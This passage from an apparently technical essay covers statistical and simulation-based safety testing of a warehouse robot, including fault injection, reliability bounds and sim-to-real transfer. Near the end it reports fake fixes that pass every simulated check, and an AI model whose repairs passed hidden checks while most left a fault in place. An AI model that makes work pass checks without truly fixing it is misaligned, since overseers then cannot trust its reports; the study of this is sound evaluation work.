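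The testers can calculate in advance how much braking force the robot can lose before it should fail. It travels 0.3 metres before braking, which leaves 0.9 metres of the new stop distance. To stop in that space from 1.5 metres per second, it must decelerate by at least 1.25 m/s². Its original brakes provide 1.5 m/s², so it will hit a standing worker if they lose more than a sixth of their force. Brakes usually wear slowly, so the simulator in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) offers gradual faults as well as sudden ones. With a gradual fault, the testers could see whether the robot reports the weakness before the brakes lose that much force.

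Testers also have to confirm that the fault took effect. *Alpha* (2026) requested camera delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds for a simulated arm. The measured delay was 0.5 seconds in all three cases, because the simulator had stored only half a second of images when the test began. Without that measurement, testers might have concluded that the arm coped equally well with all three requested delays.

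Tian and colleagues checked for this with 1,600 simulated faults. For each fault, they also ran an exact repeat and a control in which the injection changed nothing. None of the controls produced a false safety violation, and every repeat gave the same safety-relevant behaviour. All the faults took effect, but only 77 per cent presented the robot with the intended danger. In the warehouse, for example, freezing the camera after the worker has left the aisle would be a useless test, because the fault would no longer endanger the worker.

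### Does guided testing beat random testing?

Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of testing a surgical robot in simulation. The robot had to withdraw a needle from an eye through a small entry hole without touching the surrounding tissue. Each test varied the needle's two starting angles and its depth. The researchers divided the possible starting positions into 5,075 cells and sorted the failures into seven patterns, such as entering forbidden tissue directly or leaving the eye safely and then touching it from outside.

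| Method | Tests | Failures | Failure patterns | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18,412 | 624 | 6 | 52% per run on average |
| One test in every cell | 5,075 | 458 | 3 | 100% |
| Guided search | 18,412 | 16,477 | 7 | 12% per run on average |

The guided search used a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters earlier tests that failed or came close to failing. It found 26 times as many failures as random testing, but 97 per cent of them followed the same pattern, and it found only one more failure pattern than random testing did. The researchers also gave it an advantage by supplying information from earlier tests about where failures were likely. Tests that covered every cell missed four patterns, because two starting positions in the same cell can lead to different failures.

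The choice of what to vary also made a large difference. When the researchers picked random needle positions by x, y and z coordinates, the robot could carry out only 4.8 per cent of them. Generating enough valid tests took 12.4 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds using angles and depth. That difference is trivial, but all 943 failures found with x, y and z followed a single pattern, while random testing with angles and depth found fewer failures but more kinds.

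Tian and colleagues compared ways of choosing faults, using two control programs and six tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. The faults included hiding an object from the camera, delaying an arm's commands and changing an object's friction. Each method was limited to 600 tests. Their method spread its tests systematically over all 74 possible combinations of task, program and fault type, and found 182 safety failures of 27 distinct kinds. Choosing valid faults at random covered only 59 to 63 combinations in each repetition but found 197 failures of 39 kinds. A simple rule that always took the first suitable fault found the most failures, 248, but of only 8 kinds.

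The researchers fixed the systematic method's list of tests before seeing any results, so it did not use a score to choose tests. Its advantage was coverage, since a random selection can miss a task or fault type altogether, which is a problem if the new version fails there. The same comparison included 600 runs with the simulator's standard random variations but no injected faults, and none produced a safety failure. The whole study involved 14,728 test and replay records.

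Faults chosen to cause trouble can reveal weaknesses that random faults miss. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) trained simulated vehicles to merge onto a motorway despite random sensor faults. A second program then learned which faults disrupted the vehicles most, and it could cause collisions, which showed that their fault tolerance was inadequate. When that program aimed to delay traffic instead, safety sometimes improved, so delay is a poor target for tests meant to find collisions.

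For the warehouse release, the testers should use some tests to cover every fault type, choose some at random, and let an optimiser use the rest to search for low-scoring cases. They should count distinct kinds of failure, because a thousand similar late stops may all come from one bug.

### When the tests find no failure

A failure that the testers can replay proves that the software breaks the rule in that simulated scenario. If they find no failure, the software may still be dangerous in situations that their scenarios could not represent. An optimiser that controls only the worker's walking speed will never make the worker crouch. It is also unlikely to find an AI model's hidden trigger, such as a particular object, if the simulation does not include that object.

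Combinations of faults are easy to leave out. Tian and colleagues injected only one fault in each test. With a worker standing 1.2 metres away, the warehouse robot can tolerate a 10 per cent loss of braking force, which makes it stop in 1.13 metres. It can also tolerate a stop command that arrives 50 milliseconds late. With both faults, it needs 1.21 metres and touches the worker. For a similar warehouse robot, Singh and colleagues list untested combinations of delays as residual risk, along with human contact that the simulation does not represent.

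At ANYbotics, the generated tests used stationary obstacles with simple shapes, and engineers pointed out that real industrial obstacles are rarely so uniform. During field tests of the company's current release, the engineers found two new types of failure. They asked Khatiri to build simulated tests around these failures so they could diagnose them and check the fixes. Three of the eight engineers surveyed said that turning a real failure into a simulated scenario took a lot of effort.

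## How much a passed test proves

A version that passes every test can still have a failure rate above zero, and the testers can calculate how high that rate might be. The calculation is short, but its assumptions and the situations that the sandbox cannot reproduce are harder to deal with.

### The bound from runs without a failure

Let p be the probability that the warehouse robot fails to stop in time when it meets a worker. The probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, the testers set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

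(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the robot fails in at most 0.3 per cent of encounters. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, they need 29,956 clean runs, or about 30,000.

The test's 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing only clean runs. That is different from a 95 per cent probability that this version is safe enough.

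Whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough depends on how often the robots meet people. A fleet of 1,000 robots with 100 encounters each has 100,000 encounters a day:

| Failure rate to support | Clean runs needed | Time on one real robot, at one run a minute | Failures in the fleet at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days | 100 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5.7 years | 1 every 10 days |
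| 1 in 36.5 million | 109 million | 208 years | 1 a year |

Not every failure to stop injures someone, since the worker may step aside. Even so, few warehouses would accept ten a day.

If one run fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000. They have to decide before testing whether to plan 30,000 runs with no failures allowed or 47,000 with one allowed. If they plan 30,000 runs and extend the series only when one fails, a version that fails once in 10,000 encounters has a nearly 8 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent. If the engineers fix the fault, they have a new version, and its count of runs starts at zero.

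### What the bound assumes

The formula multiplies the probabilities of the single runs, which is correct only if the runs are independent. Suppose the testers reach 30,000 runs by running 1,000 scenarios 30 times each, in a simulator that gives the same result whenever a scenario is repeated. The repeats add no information, so the testers effectively have 1,000 runs and a bound of 0.3 per cent. Near-copies cause a milder form of the same problem, for example if the dummy starts a centimetre further to the left in each run.

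Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that an assessor doesn't have to assume tests are independent. They build the assessor's doubts about this into the calculation and derive a cautious bound for software that has passed all its tests.

The tests must also resemble real use. He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write the safety goal as

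E_P(s)[f(s)] < θ.

Here f(s) is 1 if the robot fails in scenario s and 0 otherwise, P(s) describes how often each scenario occurs, and θ is the highest acceptable failure rate. He and colleagues argue that, for a complex robot, it is more realistic to prove such a bound than to prove safety in every scenario. But the bound holds only for the mix of scenarios the testers sampled from.

A wrong mix of test situations can hide a serious fault. Suppose workers crouch in 1 in 100 real encounters but in only 1 in 1,000 tests, and the robot fails in 5 per cent of encounters with a crouching worker and in no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 in real use but only 1 in 20,000 in the tests, so there is a 22 per cent chance that 30,000 test runs produce no failures. The testers would then claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, although the real rate is five times that.

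Testers may still test crouching workers more often than the robot meets them, as long as they calculate a separate failure rate for those cases and weight it by 1 in 100. Tests from an optimiser that searches for failures are harder to weight, because nobody knows how often the situations it constructs would occur.

### Mills's statistical certification

Random tests that imitate real use were central to the cleanroom method of the 1980s. Mills and colleagues argued that software has statistical properties because of the way people use it, even though a program that fails under certain conditions will always fail under them.

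Certification therefore requires a specification of what the program should do and a usage model, which is a probability distribution over the ways people will use the program. For the warehouse robot, the testers might find from its logs that workers cross its path in 70 per cent of encounters, walk towards it in 25 per cent, stand still in 4 per cent and crouch in 1 per cent. A separate program then draws test cases at random in those proportions, and draws the light level and the robot's load in the same way.

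Randomly selected tests give an estimate of the robot's mean time to failure. If the robot fails four times in 40 hours of these tests, the simplest estimate is 10 hours. *Cleanroom certification model* describes a statistical model that uses timing data from such tests to estimate the mean time to failure at release.

Mills and colleagues compare the process to certifying the net worth of a bank, where accountants first establish the facts and then apply a prescribed calculation. They concede that no measure of software quality is best in every case, and that choosing one is a business judgement. For a safety function, a drawback of mean time to failure is that it counts a stop 2 centimetres too late the same as a full-speed collision.

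When engineers fix an error during certification, the testers use the earlier results to estimate how reliability has grown from one fix to the next, and they certify the final version on that basis. This needs far fewer tests than starting again, but it assumes that the latest fix worked about as well as the earlier ones. Engineers have little reason to assume this if they retrain the person detector because it missed one worker, since the new weights may cause other misses.

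### The limits described in 1993

In 1993, two papers examined how far such methods can go. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. If a program handles K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with probability p, the probability of a failure within time t is

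P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

A small chance of error on each input adds up quickly. A detector that processes 10 images a second and makes a dangerous mistake on one image in a million has a 3.5 per cent chance of making at least one within an hour. To meet the one-in-a-billion requirement at 10 inputs a second, the chance of a dangerous mistake on each input must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Such a program would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Estimating how reliability grows as bugs are fixed does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which each bug fix had cut a program's failure probability to roughly a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

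They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They warn that such systems are seldom real-time, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

The warehouse robot's protective stop comes close to this exception, since each robot needs it only about 100 times a day. If a simulated encounter takes 10 seconds, 1,000 simulators running in parallel could complete the 109 million runs from the table above in less than two weeks. The remaining obstacle is whether the simulated encounters are realistic enough to count as evidence.

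Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After running for 500 hours without failure, the robot has an even chance of lasting another 500 and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 5,000. An observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

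Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because engineers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total testing time needed to reach a mean time to failure of 289 time units was 22 times that mean. For a mean of 1,054, it was 70 times the mean. They add that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that a reliability figure applies only to the environment where it was measured.

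These arguments concern extreme requirements, and testing can support more modest ones. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the example of the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. By the formula above, about 3,000 tests without a failure would support that figure at 95 per cent confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

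### Comparing the old and new versions on the same scenarios

Engineers often want to know only whether the new version is better than the old one. The most efficient test is to run both on the same scenarios, with the same starting positions and random seeds. In an invented example, the testers do this with 1,000 scenarios:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 960 | 6 |
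| **Old version fails** | 18 | 16 |

The new version fixes 18 failures and causes 6 others. Both versions had the same result in the remaining 976 scenarios, so those do not help to decide between them. If neither version were better, each of the 24 scenarios with different results would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The probability of six or fewer heads in 24 tosses is 190,051/2²⁴, or about 0.0113. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.023. The improvement is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

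If each version had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 scenarios, the same totals of 34 and 22 failures would give a p-value of about 0.10. One set might have been harder than the other by chance, and running both versions on the same scenarios rules out that explanation.

The p-value is not enough to decide whether to release the new version, because it does not account for how serious the failures are. The 18 old failures may be stops that came a centimetre too late in dim light, while the 6 new ones may be collisions with crouching workers. The engineers should therefore examine each of the 6 new failures, since any one of them may be reason enough to reject the release.

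The count also doesn't reflect how often each scenario occurs. If each of the 18 fixed situations arises once in 100,000 encounters and each of the 6 newly failing ones arises once in 10,000, the new version prevents 18 failures per 100,000 encounters and causes 60.

Flaky tests can produce apparent fixes and regressions. If both versions fail at random in 1 per cent of runs, 1,000 pairs will show about ten apparent fixes and ten apparent regressions even if the software has not changed. The testers can rerun the pairs whose results differed to see which differences persist. The p-value is also valid only if the engineers compared one new version, because the best of many candidate edits may lead by chance.

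If the testers find no regressions, the earlier formula applies again. With 1,000 representative pairs, they can be 95 per cent confident that the new version fails in at most 0.3 per cent of encounters that the old one would have handled correctly.

### What the old version's record can support

The old warehouse software may have been in use for years, and its engineers will want some of that record to count as evidence for its replacement. Regulators accept arguments of this kind. French railway law, for example, requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as it was before.

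Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much such an argument supports. An assessor states a few beliefs about the old system's failure rate, and a confidence c that the new system is no worse. Many different combinations of failure rates fit those beliefs. The researchers calculate the worst case, meaning the highest expected failure rate of the new system that the beliefs and the test results allow. In their examples, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new system is no worse:

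| Belief about the old system | Clean runs of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands | 0 | 10.1% |
| It is 99% certain to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.104% |
| The same | 10,000 | 0.100% |
| The same, with a 50% chance that it has no faults | 10,000 | 0.0037% |

Without tests, the old system's record supports very little, because the remaining 10 per cent of doubt allows for a new system that always fails. A thousand clean runs rule that out. More runs hardly lower the bound, because the assessor's beliefs allow both systems to fail on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands. The bound falls much further only if the assessor can say more about how good the old system might be, for example that it may have no faults.

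That belief is not credible for the warehouse robot's person detector, which engineers retrained because they knew it had trouble in poor light. It might be reasonable for a stop rule a few lines long that someone has formally proved correct.

An assessor can also describe a full range of beliefs about the old system instead of a single limit. In one example, with an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same 90 per cent confidence, the floor drops to about 1 in 10,000. The floor disappears only if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse.

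#### Why the old record makes an optimistic starting point

Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessor who is certain the new system is an improvement will still be too optimistic if they treat it as if it were the old one and then update that belief with the new test results. The assessor may think this approach is cautious.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the old version either never fails or fails in 10 per cent of encounters, with equal probability. An assessor assumes the same of the new version, then sees it complete 100 encounters without a failure. A version that fails 10 per cent of the time would almost never do that, so the new version's expected failure rate drops to about 3 in a million.

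But a partial improvement can make a fault harder to find without making it rare enough. For example, the engineers may have cut the failure rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The new version is better, as the assessor believed, but it still has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests. If the assessor allows for this possibility, the expected failure rate after 100 passes is about 0.27 per cent, 1,000 times higher than if the assessor ignores it.

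#### Does prior evidence reduce the testing needed?

Taking the old system's record into account can reduce the testing needed if the evaluator is certain that the new system is no worse, but can increase it if the evaluator is less sure. With complete certainty, Littlewood and colleagues needed 100,000 failure-free runs to support a failure rate of 2.63 in 100,000. A standard calculation at 99 per cent confidence, which ignores the old system, requires 175,000. With 90 per cent certainty, the same 100,000 runs supported a rate of only 11.4 in 100,000, for which the standard calculation requires 40,394. The comparison is rough, because their method bounds the expected failure rate and the standard calculation gives a confidence limit.

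The saving therefore depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has estimated it. For a bug fix, they suggest 50 per cent as a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. A much higher value would be hard to justify for the warehouse release, because it shortens the stop distance as well as retraining the detector. If the engineers restored the old distance and kept the old detector running alongside the new one, c could be much higher, provided the extra processing did not delay the stop.

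A good record of earlier releases is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer without prior knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a team that has released eight safe updates, that is 90 per cent. They accept that a good record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao extend the approach from expected failure rates to confidence bounds, and to other claims such as "proven in use".

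### The floor set by unmodelled conditions

All these bounds apply only to situations the sandbox can produce. Singh and colleagues give the example of a driving simulation that varies the weather extensively but never combines a hidden pedestrian with delayed braking. The warehouse simulator may not include plastic film on the floor or workers on scooters.

Let u be the share of real encounters that the sandbox cannot represent. In the remaining share, 1 − u, the tests limit the failure rate to p. For the encounters outside the sandbox, the tests provide no limit, so the robot might fail in all of them. The guaranteed bound on the overall failure rate is therefore

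(1 − u)p + u.

If u is 1 per cent and the testers have shown that p is at most 1 in 10,000, the bound is 1.01 per cent. A billion more clean runs would bring the limit on p close to zero, but the bound would stay above 1 per cent. For the fleet with 100,000 encounters a day, the tests alone could not rule out 1,000 failures a day.

The real failure rate would probably be much lower, since a robot that has never encountered a scooter in simulation may well stop for one, but the testers need other evidence to claim that. If trials with real scooters and slippery floors showed that the robot fails in at most 10 per cent of such cases, the bound would fall to about 0.11 per cent. The engineers could also extend the simulator, or make the robot slow down when it encounters something unfamiliar.

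The testers must estimate u from the real warehouse. If they examine 299 randomly chosen encounters and find that the sandbox could have reproduced all of them, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 1 per cent for u, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that u is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such encounters, as many as testing the stop to that level would take without a simulator. Watching recorded encounters is safer than staging them, but a recording may not show that the floor was slippery. The simulator can also give wrong results for situations it does represent, though testers can partly correct these errors with a few real runs.

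### The weakest-link rule

A statistical bound can be very low even if nobody has checked something on which it depends, such as the reaction time of the robot's own computer. The rule by which Singh and colleagues limit a claim to its weakest necessary evidence exposes such gaps. They list fifteen properties of a test environment, such as realistic timing, realistic motors and evidence that results carry over to the real robot. For a particular claim, assessors grade the evidence for each property as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, and treat evidence too unclear to grade as Absent. The rule is

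L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D).

D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of properties the claim cannot hold without, e(d) is the grade for property d, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have.

In one worked example, a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot arm and completes most of its tasks in simulation. The testers have also run different models on the same tasks in simulation and on a real robot, to see whether the simulated and real tests rank the models in the same order. Someone then claims that the arm is safe to work beside people.

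The evidence is Strong for recording what happened, varying the scenarios and running many of them. The paired trials make the evidence for transfer Moderate, but only for ordinary tasks. Nobody has validated the contact forces or measured the delay from camera to movement under load, and the tests did not include objects that might trigger hidden behaviour in the model. The evidence on those three points is Weak, so the safety claim is Weak too. A narrower claim about how the model performs on ordinary tasks could have a higher grade.

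If an independent safety device guards the arm, the claim may rest on that device rather than on the VLA's perception. Singh and colleagues let the device raise a grade only after testers have examined it separately.

Both the grades and the choice of necessary properties depend on judgement. A team that wants to release its software has an incentive to leave out the property with the worst grade. Singh and colleagues forbid this omission but cannot prevent it. They also state that the rule gives neither a probability of safety nor a lower limit on reliability. Two claims graded Weak may differ a thousandfold in actual risk. Strong grades for every property do not prove a claim either, because faults that are harmless alone can cause a collision together.

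## How well simulated results predict real robots

The new warehouse software may pass every test in the sandbox and still fail on a real robot in the warehouse. Transfer is the degree to which sandbox results hold on the real robot in use. Engineers can study transfer by checking whether a simulator reproduces known bugs from real robots. They can also run the same software in simulation and on a real robot and compare the outcomes.

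### Past bugs in simulation

Two studies of past bugs, from 2017 and 2018, suggested that important bugs can be found without field testing, contrary to what many robot developers used to believe. Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?*, examined bugs in the navigation software of an academic outdoor robot and concluded that even a crude simulation could reveal most of them. Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2020), in *The virtual lands of Oz*, later reported that only one of the 33 bugs needed a highly realistic simulation, because it involved mechanical vibration.

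Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, did the same for ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, model planes and small ground vehicles. They searched more than 29,000 recorded code changes, identified 228 bug fixes and asked what it would take to trigger each bug. One bug can appear in several rows:

| What it took to trigger or observe the bug | Bugs out of 228 |
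|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| Failsafe or recovery behaviour | 10 |
| A particular configuration | 81 |

Of the ten bugs that needed hardware, five were in code written for one specific platform and four affected the vehicle's lights and sounds. The last appeared only on a computer with little memory.

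Configuration mattered far more often. In one case, a programmer had forgotten a "break" statement, so a command to release the parachute also started a motor test. The bug existed only in software compiled with the parachute function, and it appeared when the operator sent the command while the motors were disarmed. A simulator can easily reproduce this, but only if the testers switch on the parachute function. The warehouse testers should likewise run the new version with the settings of each site that will use it, since a stop zone that works with one site's camera height may not work with another's.

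The results are encouraging, but they probably overstate what simulation would find in advance. Timperley and colleagues mostly judged each bug by reading the code change and its description, and ran the faulty version only in some cases. They also studied only bugs that developers had already found and fixed, often without knowing whether the developers had found them in flight or in a simulator. Simulation can be expected to reproduce bugs that were found there. A tester who doesn't know about a bug still has to come across the commands and settings that trigger it.

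The ArduPilot study also covered ordinary code with a fairly simple control loop, while the warehouse detector is a neural network that can fail because of how an image looks.

Some hardware faults may be easier to find without running the code. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) attributes half of the hardware bugs it collected to developers mismanaging hardware resources, such as by allocating or releasing them incorrectly. Simulation may miss these bugs because a simulated camera may have no such resource to release. The study suggests static methods that check the code for inconsistencies with the hardware interface's documentation.

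### The same robot in simulation and in the field

Stronger evidence comes from Oz, a weeding robot that its French manufacturer, Naïo Technologies, tested in the field and Robert and colleagues tested separately in simulation. Oz weighs 120 kilograms with its tools and drives between rows of vegetables at 0.4 metres per second. Naïo had a simulator but thought it too unrealistic for serious testing, and usually ran a single simulated mission before taking the robot to a field. Robert and colleagues generated many random crop fields in the simulator and compared the failures with those from five of Naïo's field sessions. They designed the simulated tests and analysed the resulting failures without knowing the field results.

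| Problem | Field tests | Simulated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty U-turns at the end of a row | Found | Found |
| Wrong direction after losing sight of the plants | Found | Found |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Found | Found, after a change to the pass criteria |
| One marker stake seen as two | Found | Missed |
| Skidding that upsets the position estimate | Found | Missed |
| U-turns that take up too much space | Not found | Found |
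| Late stop after an error | Did not occur | False alarm |
| Excessive speed downhill | Did not occur | False alarm |

The simulator revealed three of the five real problems that field tests had found, and one they had missed. The U-turn problem accounted for 15 of the 23 failures in the field, and Naïo eventually rewrote that function from scratch. More simulation could have exposed it earlier and more cheaply, since a half-day field session included only one or two hours of testing.

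The simulation missed the double stake because its images were too clean, and the skidding because its model of wheels on soil was too simple. Similar gaps would be a concern for the warehouse release, because its detector has to work with dim camera images and its shorter stop distance leaves little room for a slippery floor. A simulator as crude as Naïo's could catch many mistakes in the stop logic and still miss the two faults most likely to injure someone.

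The simulated robot also aligned poorly, wandering at the start of a row, but this went undetected because the researchers had switched off the check on its distance from the vegetables. A revised check caught the problem. In the field, the operators had not measured how much space the U-turns took, so the robot may have exceeded the limit without anyone noticing.

One false alarm came from a bug in the simulator's scripts and the other from its simplified physics. Such errors take time to investigate, and engineers who have investigated several may dismiss a real failure as another false alarm. The comparison is also incomplete. Nobody had diagnosed one other problem, with detecting the end of a row, and there were too many simulated failures for the researchers to review each one with Naïo, so some may have had causes that are not in the table.

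### Faults that every simulated mission misses

A simulator that can reproduce a bug may still fail to show whether the bug is gone. In *RoboBugBench*, Tuzikov (2026) prepared 38 bug cases for Nav2, the ROS 2 navigation software that includes the Collision Monitor, and kept the 33 in which the faulty and corrected versions behaved differently in repeated simulations. Because he selected cases using this test, the result is not evidence that simulation can reveal 87 per cent of navigation bugs. In some of the rejected cases, the apparent difference came from mission timing.

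For 11 of the bugs, Tuzikov then wrote a fake fix that suppressed the symptom without repairing the fault. All 11 fake fixes passed every simulated check, as did five genuine fixes that differed from the original ones, so the checks did not distinguish real repairs from fake ones.

Part of the problem was that the checks tested each run separately against a tolerance derived from the correct version. When Tuzikov instead compared the whole distribution of results from the same runs, he caught four of the fake fixes and rejected none of the five genuine ones. A looser statistical threshold caught seven fake fixes but also rejected one genuine fix.

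The others could not be detected from what the checks measured. One bug made a program that estimates the robot's position divide by zero when a setting was changed to zero. The fake fix accepted the new value and reported success, but stored the value where the program never read it. The program then ignored legitimate changes to the setting too, but this did not alter the robot's path.

Something similar could happen in the warehouse if an engineer shortened the camera timeout from 0.3 seconds to 0.1, and the software confirmed the change but kept using 0.3. The robot would drive as it should while the camera worked, so more runs of the same missions would not reveal the problem. The testers would have to record the timeout actually in use, or freeze the camera and time the response.

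Dan (2026), in *RoboDx*, describes a fault that stays hidden until a second one appears. One fault cut a simulated robot's steering response to a tenth of the correct value, and the other removed a rule that limits its speed command while it turns. The robot failed 6 of 21 test missions with the steering fault alone and 16 with both faults. With the steering repaired but the speed rule still missing, it passed all 21.

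Dan built 50 such tasks with two faults each and gave them to AI models. Claude Opus 5.5's repairs passed every hidden check on 49 tasks, but only 17 of those repairs removed both faults. Of the 32 faults left behind, 18 were settings whose correct value the documentation did not state, so the model may have identified the cause and still left them in place.

Both studies took place entirely in simulation, but the hidden faults matter when the software moves to a real robot. A worn wheel motor could slow the turn much as the weak steering did, and the missing speed rule would then start to cause problems. Repeating the missions with degraded motors and sensors could reveal such a fault before release.

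### Measuring agreement for learned policies

Researchers who work with learned robot policies (neural networks that choose the robot's movements) usually ask instead whether a policy that does well in simulation also does well in reality. They measure this mainly by how strongly success rates in simulation and reality correlate, and by how closely the two rankings of policies agree.

Let xᵢ be the success rate of policy i in simulation and yᵢ its success rate on the real robot. The usual (Pearson) correlation is

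r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. It is 1 if the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line. Ranking agreement depends only on whether both tests put the policies in the same order.

Suppose the warehouse engineers have trained three policies for placing boxes on the packing table:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Error |
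|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 |

The simulator ranks the three policies perfectly and the correlation is exactly 1, but every simulated success rate is 30 percentage points too high. An engineer can use the simulator to pick the best of the three policies, but not to predict whether policy A will place nine boxes out of ten. A comparison should report the average absolute error, here 0.30, alongside the correlation, because the correlation doesn't show this error.

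Ranking measures can also account for how much a mistake matters. One such measure, the mean maximum rank violation, compares each policy with those the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it. It takes the largest difference in real success rate for each policy, then averages these values across all policies. If the simulator had swapped B and C, the value would be 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C, or 0.067 on average. Swapping two policies with almost equal real success rates would give a much lower average.

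With only three policies, a perfect ranking is weak evidence, because a random order would be correct one time in six. The real results are also uncertain. If the engineers ran policies A and B 20 times each on real robots, B would beat A about a fifth of the time even though A is better, and a simulator that ranked them correctly would appear to be wrong.

### Comparisons with real trials

SIMPLER, which Li, Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, made this kind of comparison popular. It simulates the real test setups of two robots, a mobile robot from Google and the small WidowX arm, in tasks that include picking up a drinks can, opening a drawer and putting a carrot on a plate. To make the simulation more realistic, the researchers tuned the simulated arm to follow recorded real movements and inserted photographs of the real background into the images. They ran several policies in simulation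 and on the real robots, reported strong correlations between the results, and introduced the rank violation measure described above. The comparison measured task completion but not how often a robot would hurt someone.

Later work replaced the hand-built scenes with learned world models. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team described a simulator based on the company's video model Veo. The team tested eight versions of its policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot and compared the results with more than 1,600 real runs. It reported that the simulator could predict which versions would perform better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. The team also used generated scenes to search for unsafe behaviour. Engineers can learn from these scenes what might go wrong, but not how often it would happen on a real robot.

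Jeon and Ye's comparison for RoboWorld was also about progress on tasks, not safety. None of these results necessarily holds for a new simulator, robot or type of task. A simulator that ranks policies correctly at picking up cans may rank them badly at handling sagging cardboard boxes, where contact forces matter more.

### Why a good ranking is weak evidence about accidents

The policy that completes the most tasks may also be the most dangerous. Suppose policy A completes the most because it moves quickly and passes close to people, and it touches a worker in 30 of every 10,000 runs, while policy C does so in 1 of every 10,000. A simulator that correctly ranks the policies by task completion will put A first, and a warehouse that chooses A on that basis will have a policy that touches workers 30 times as often as C.

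Testers usually do too few real runs to rank the policies by accidents instead, because accidents are rare. If the Gemini Robotics team spread its 1,600 runs evenly across the eight versions, each had 200. A policy that injures someone once in 1,000 runs would have an 82 per cent chance of completing 200 runs without an injury. Most such policies would therefore have a measured accident rate of zero, leaving testers no differences to correlate with the simulated results.

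The simulation may also omit the conditions that determine whether contact is dangerous. A policy can pass a large simulated test suite and then make unsafe contact on a real robot if the simulated gripper and clock are too idealised, as in a hypothetical case that Singh and colleagues describe. If these errors affect all policies alike, the simulation can still rank the policies correctly.

Measurements that vary in every run, such as the smallest distance to a person, the peak contact force or the reaction time, are more useful for comparing simulation with reality. A few dozen real runs are enough to notice that the real robot typically travels 10 centimetres further before stopping than the simulated one, even if it never hits the dummy.

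### Correcting a simulated average with a few real runs

If the simulator's error is measurable, testers can correct for it. They run many simulated tests, repeat a smaller number on the real robot under matching conditions, and calculate

corrected rate = simulated average + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of thousands of simulated runs. The testers recreate 100 of these runs with the real robot, using the same boxes and starting positions. The real robot succeeds in 80 of them, and the simulated one succeeded in 88. The average difference is 0.80 − 0.88 = −0.08, so the corrected success rate is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82.

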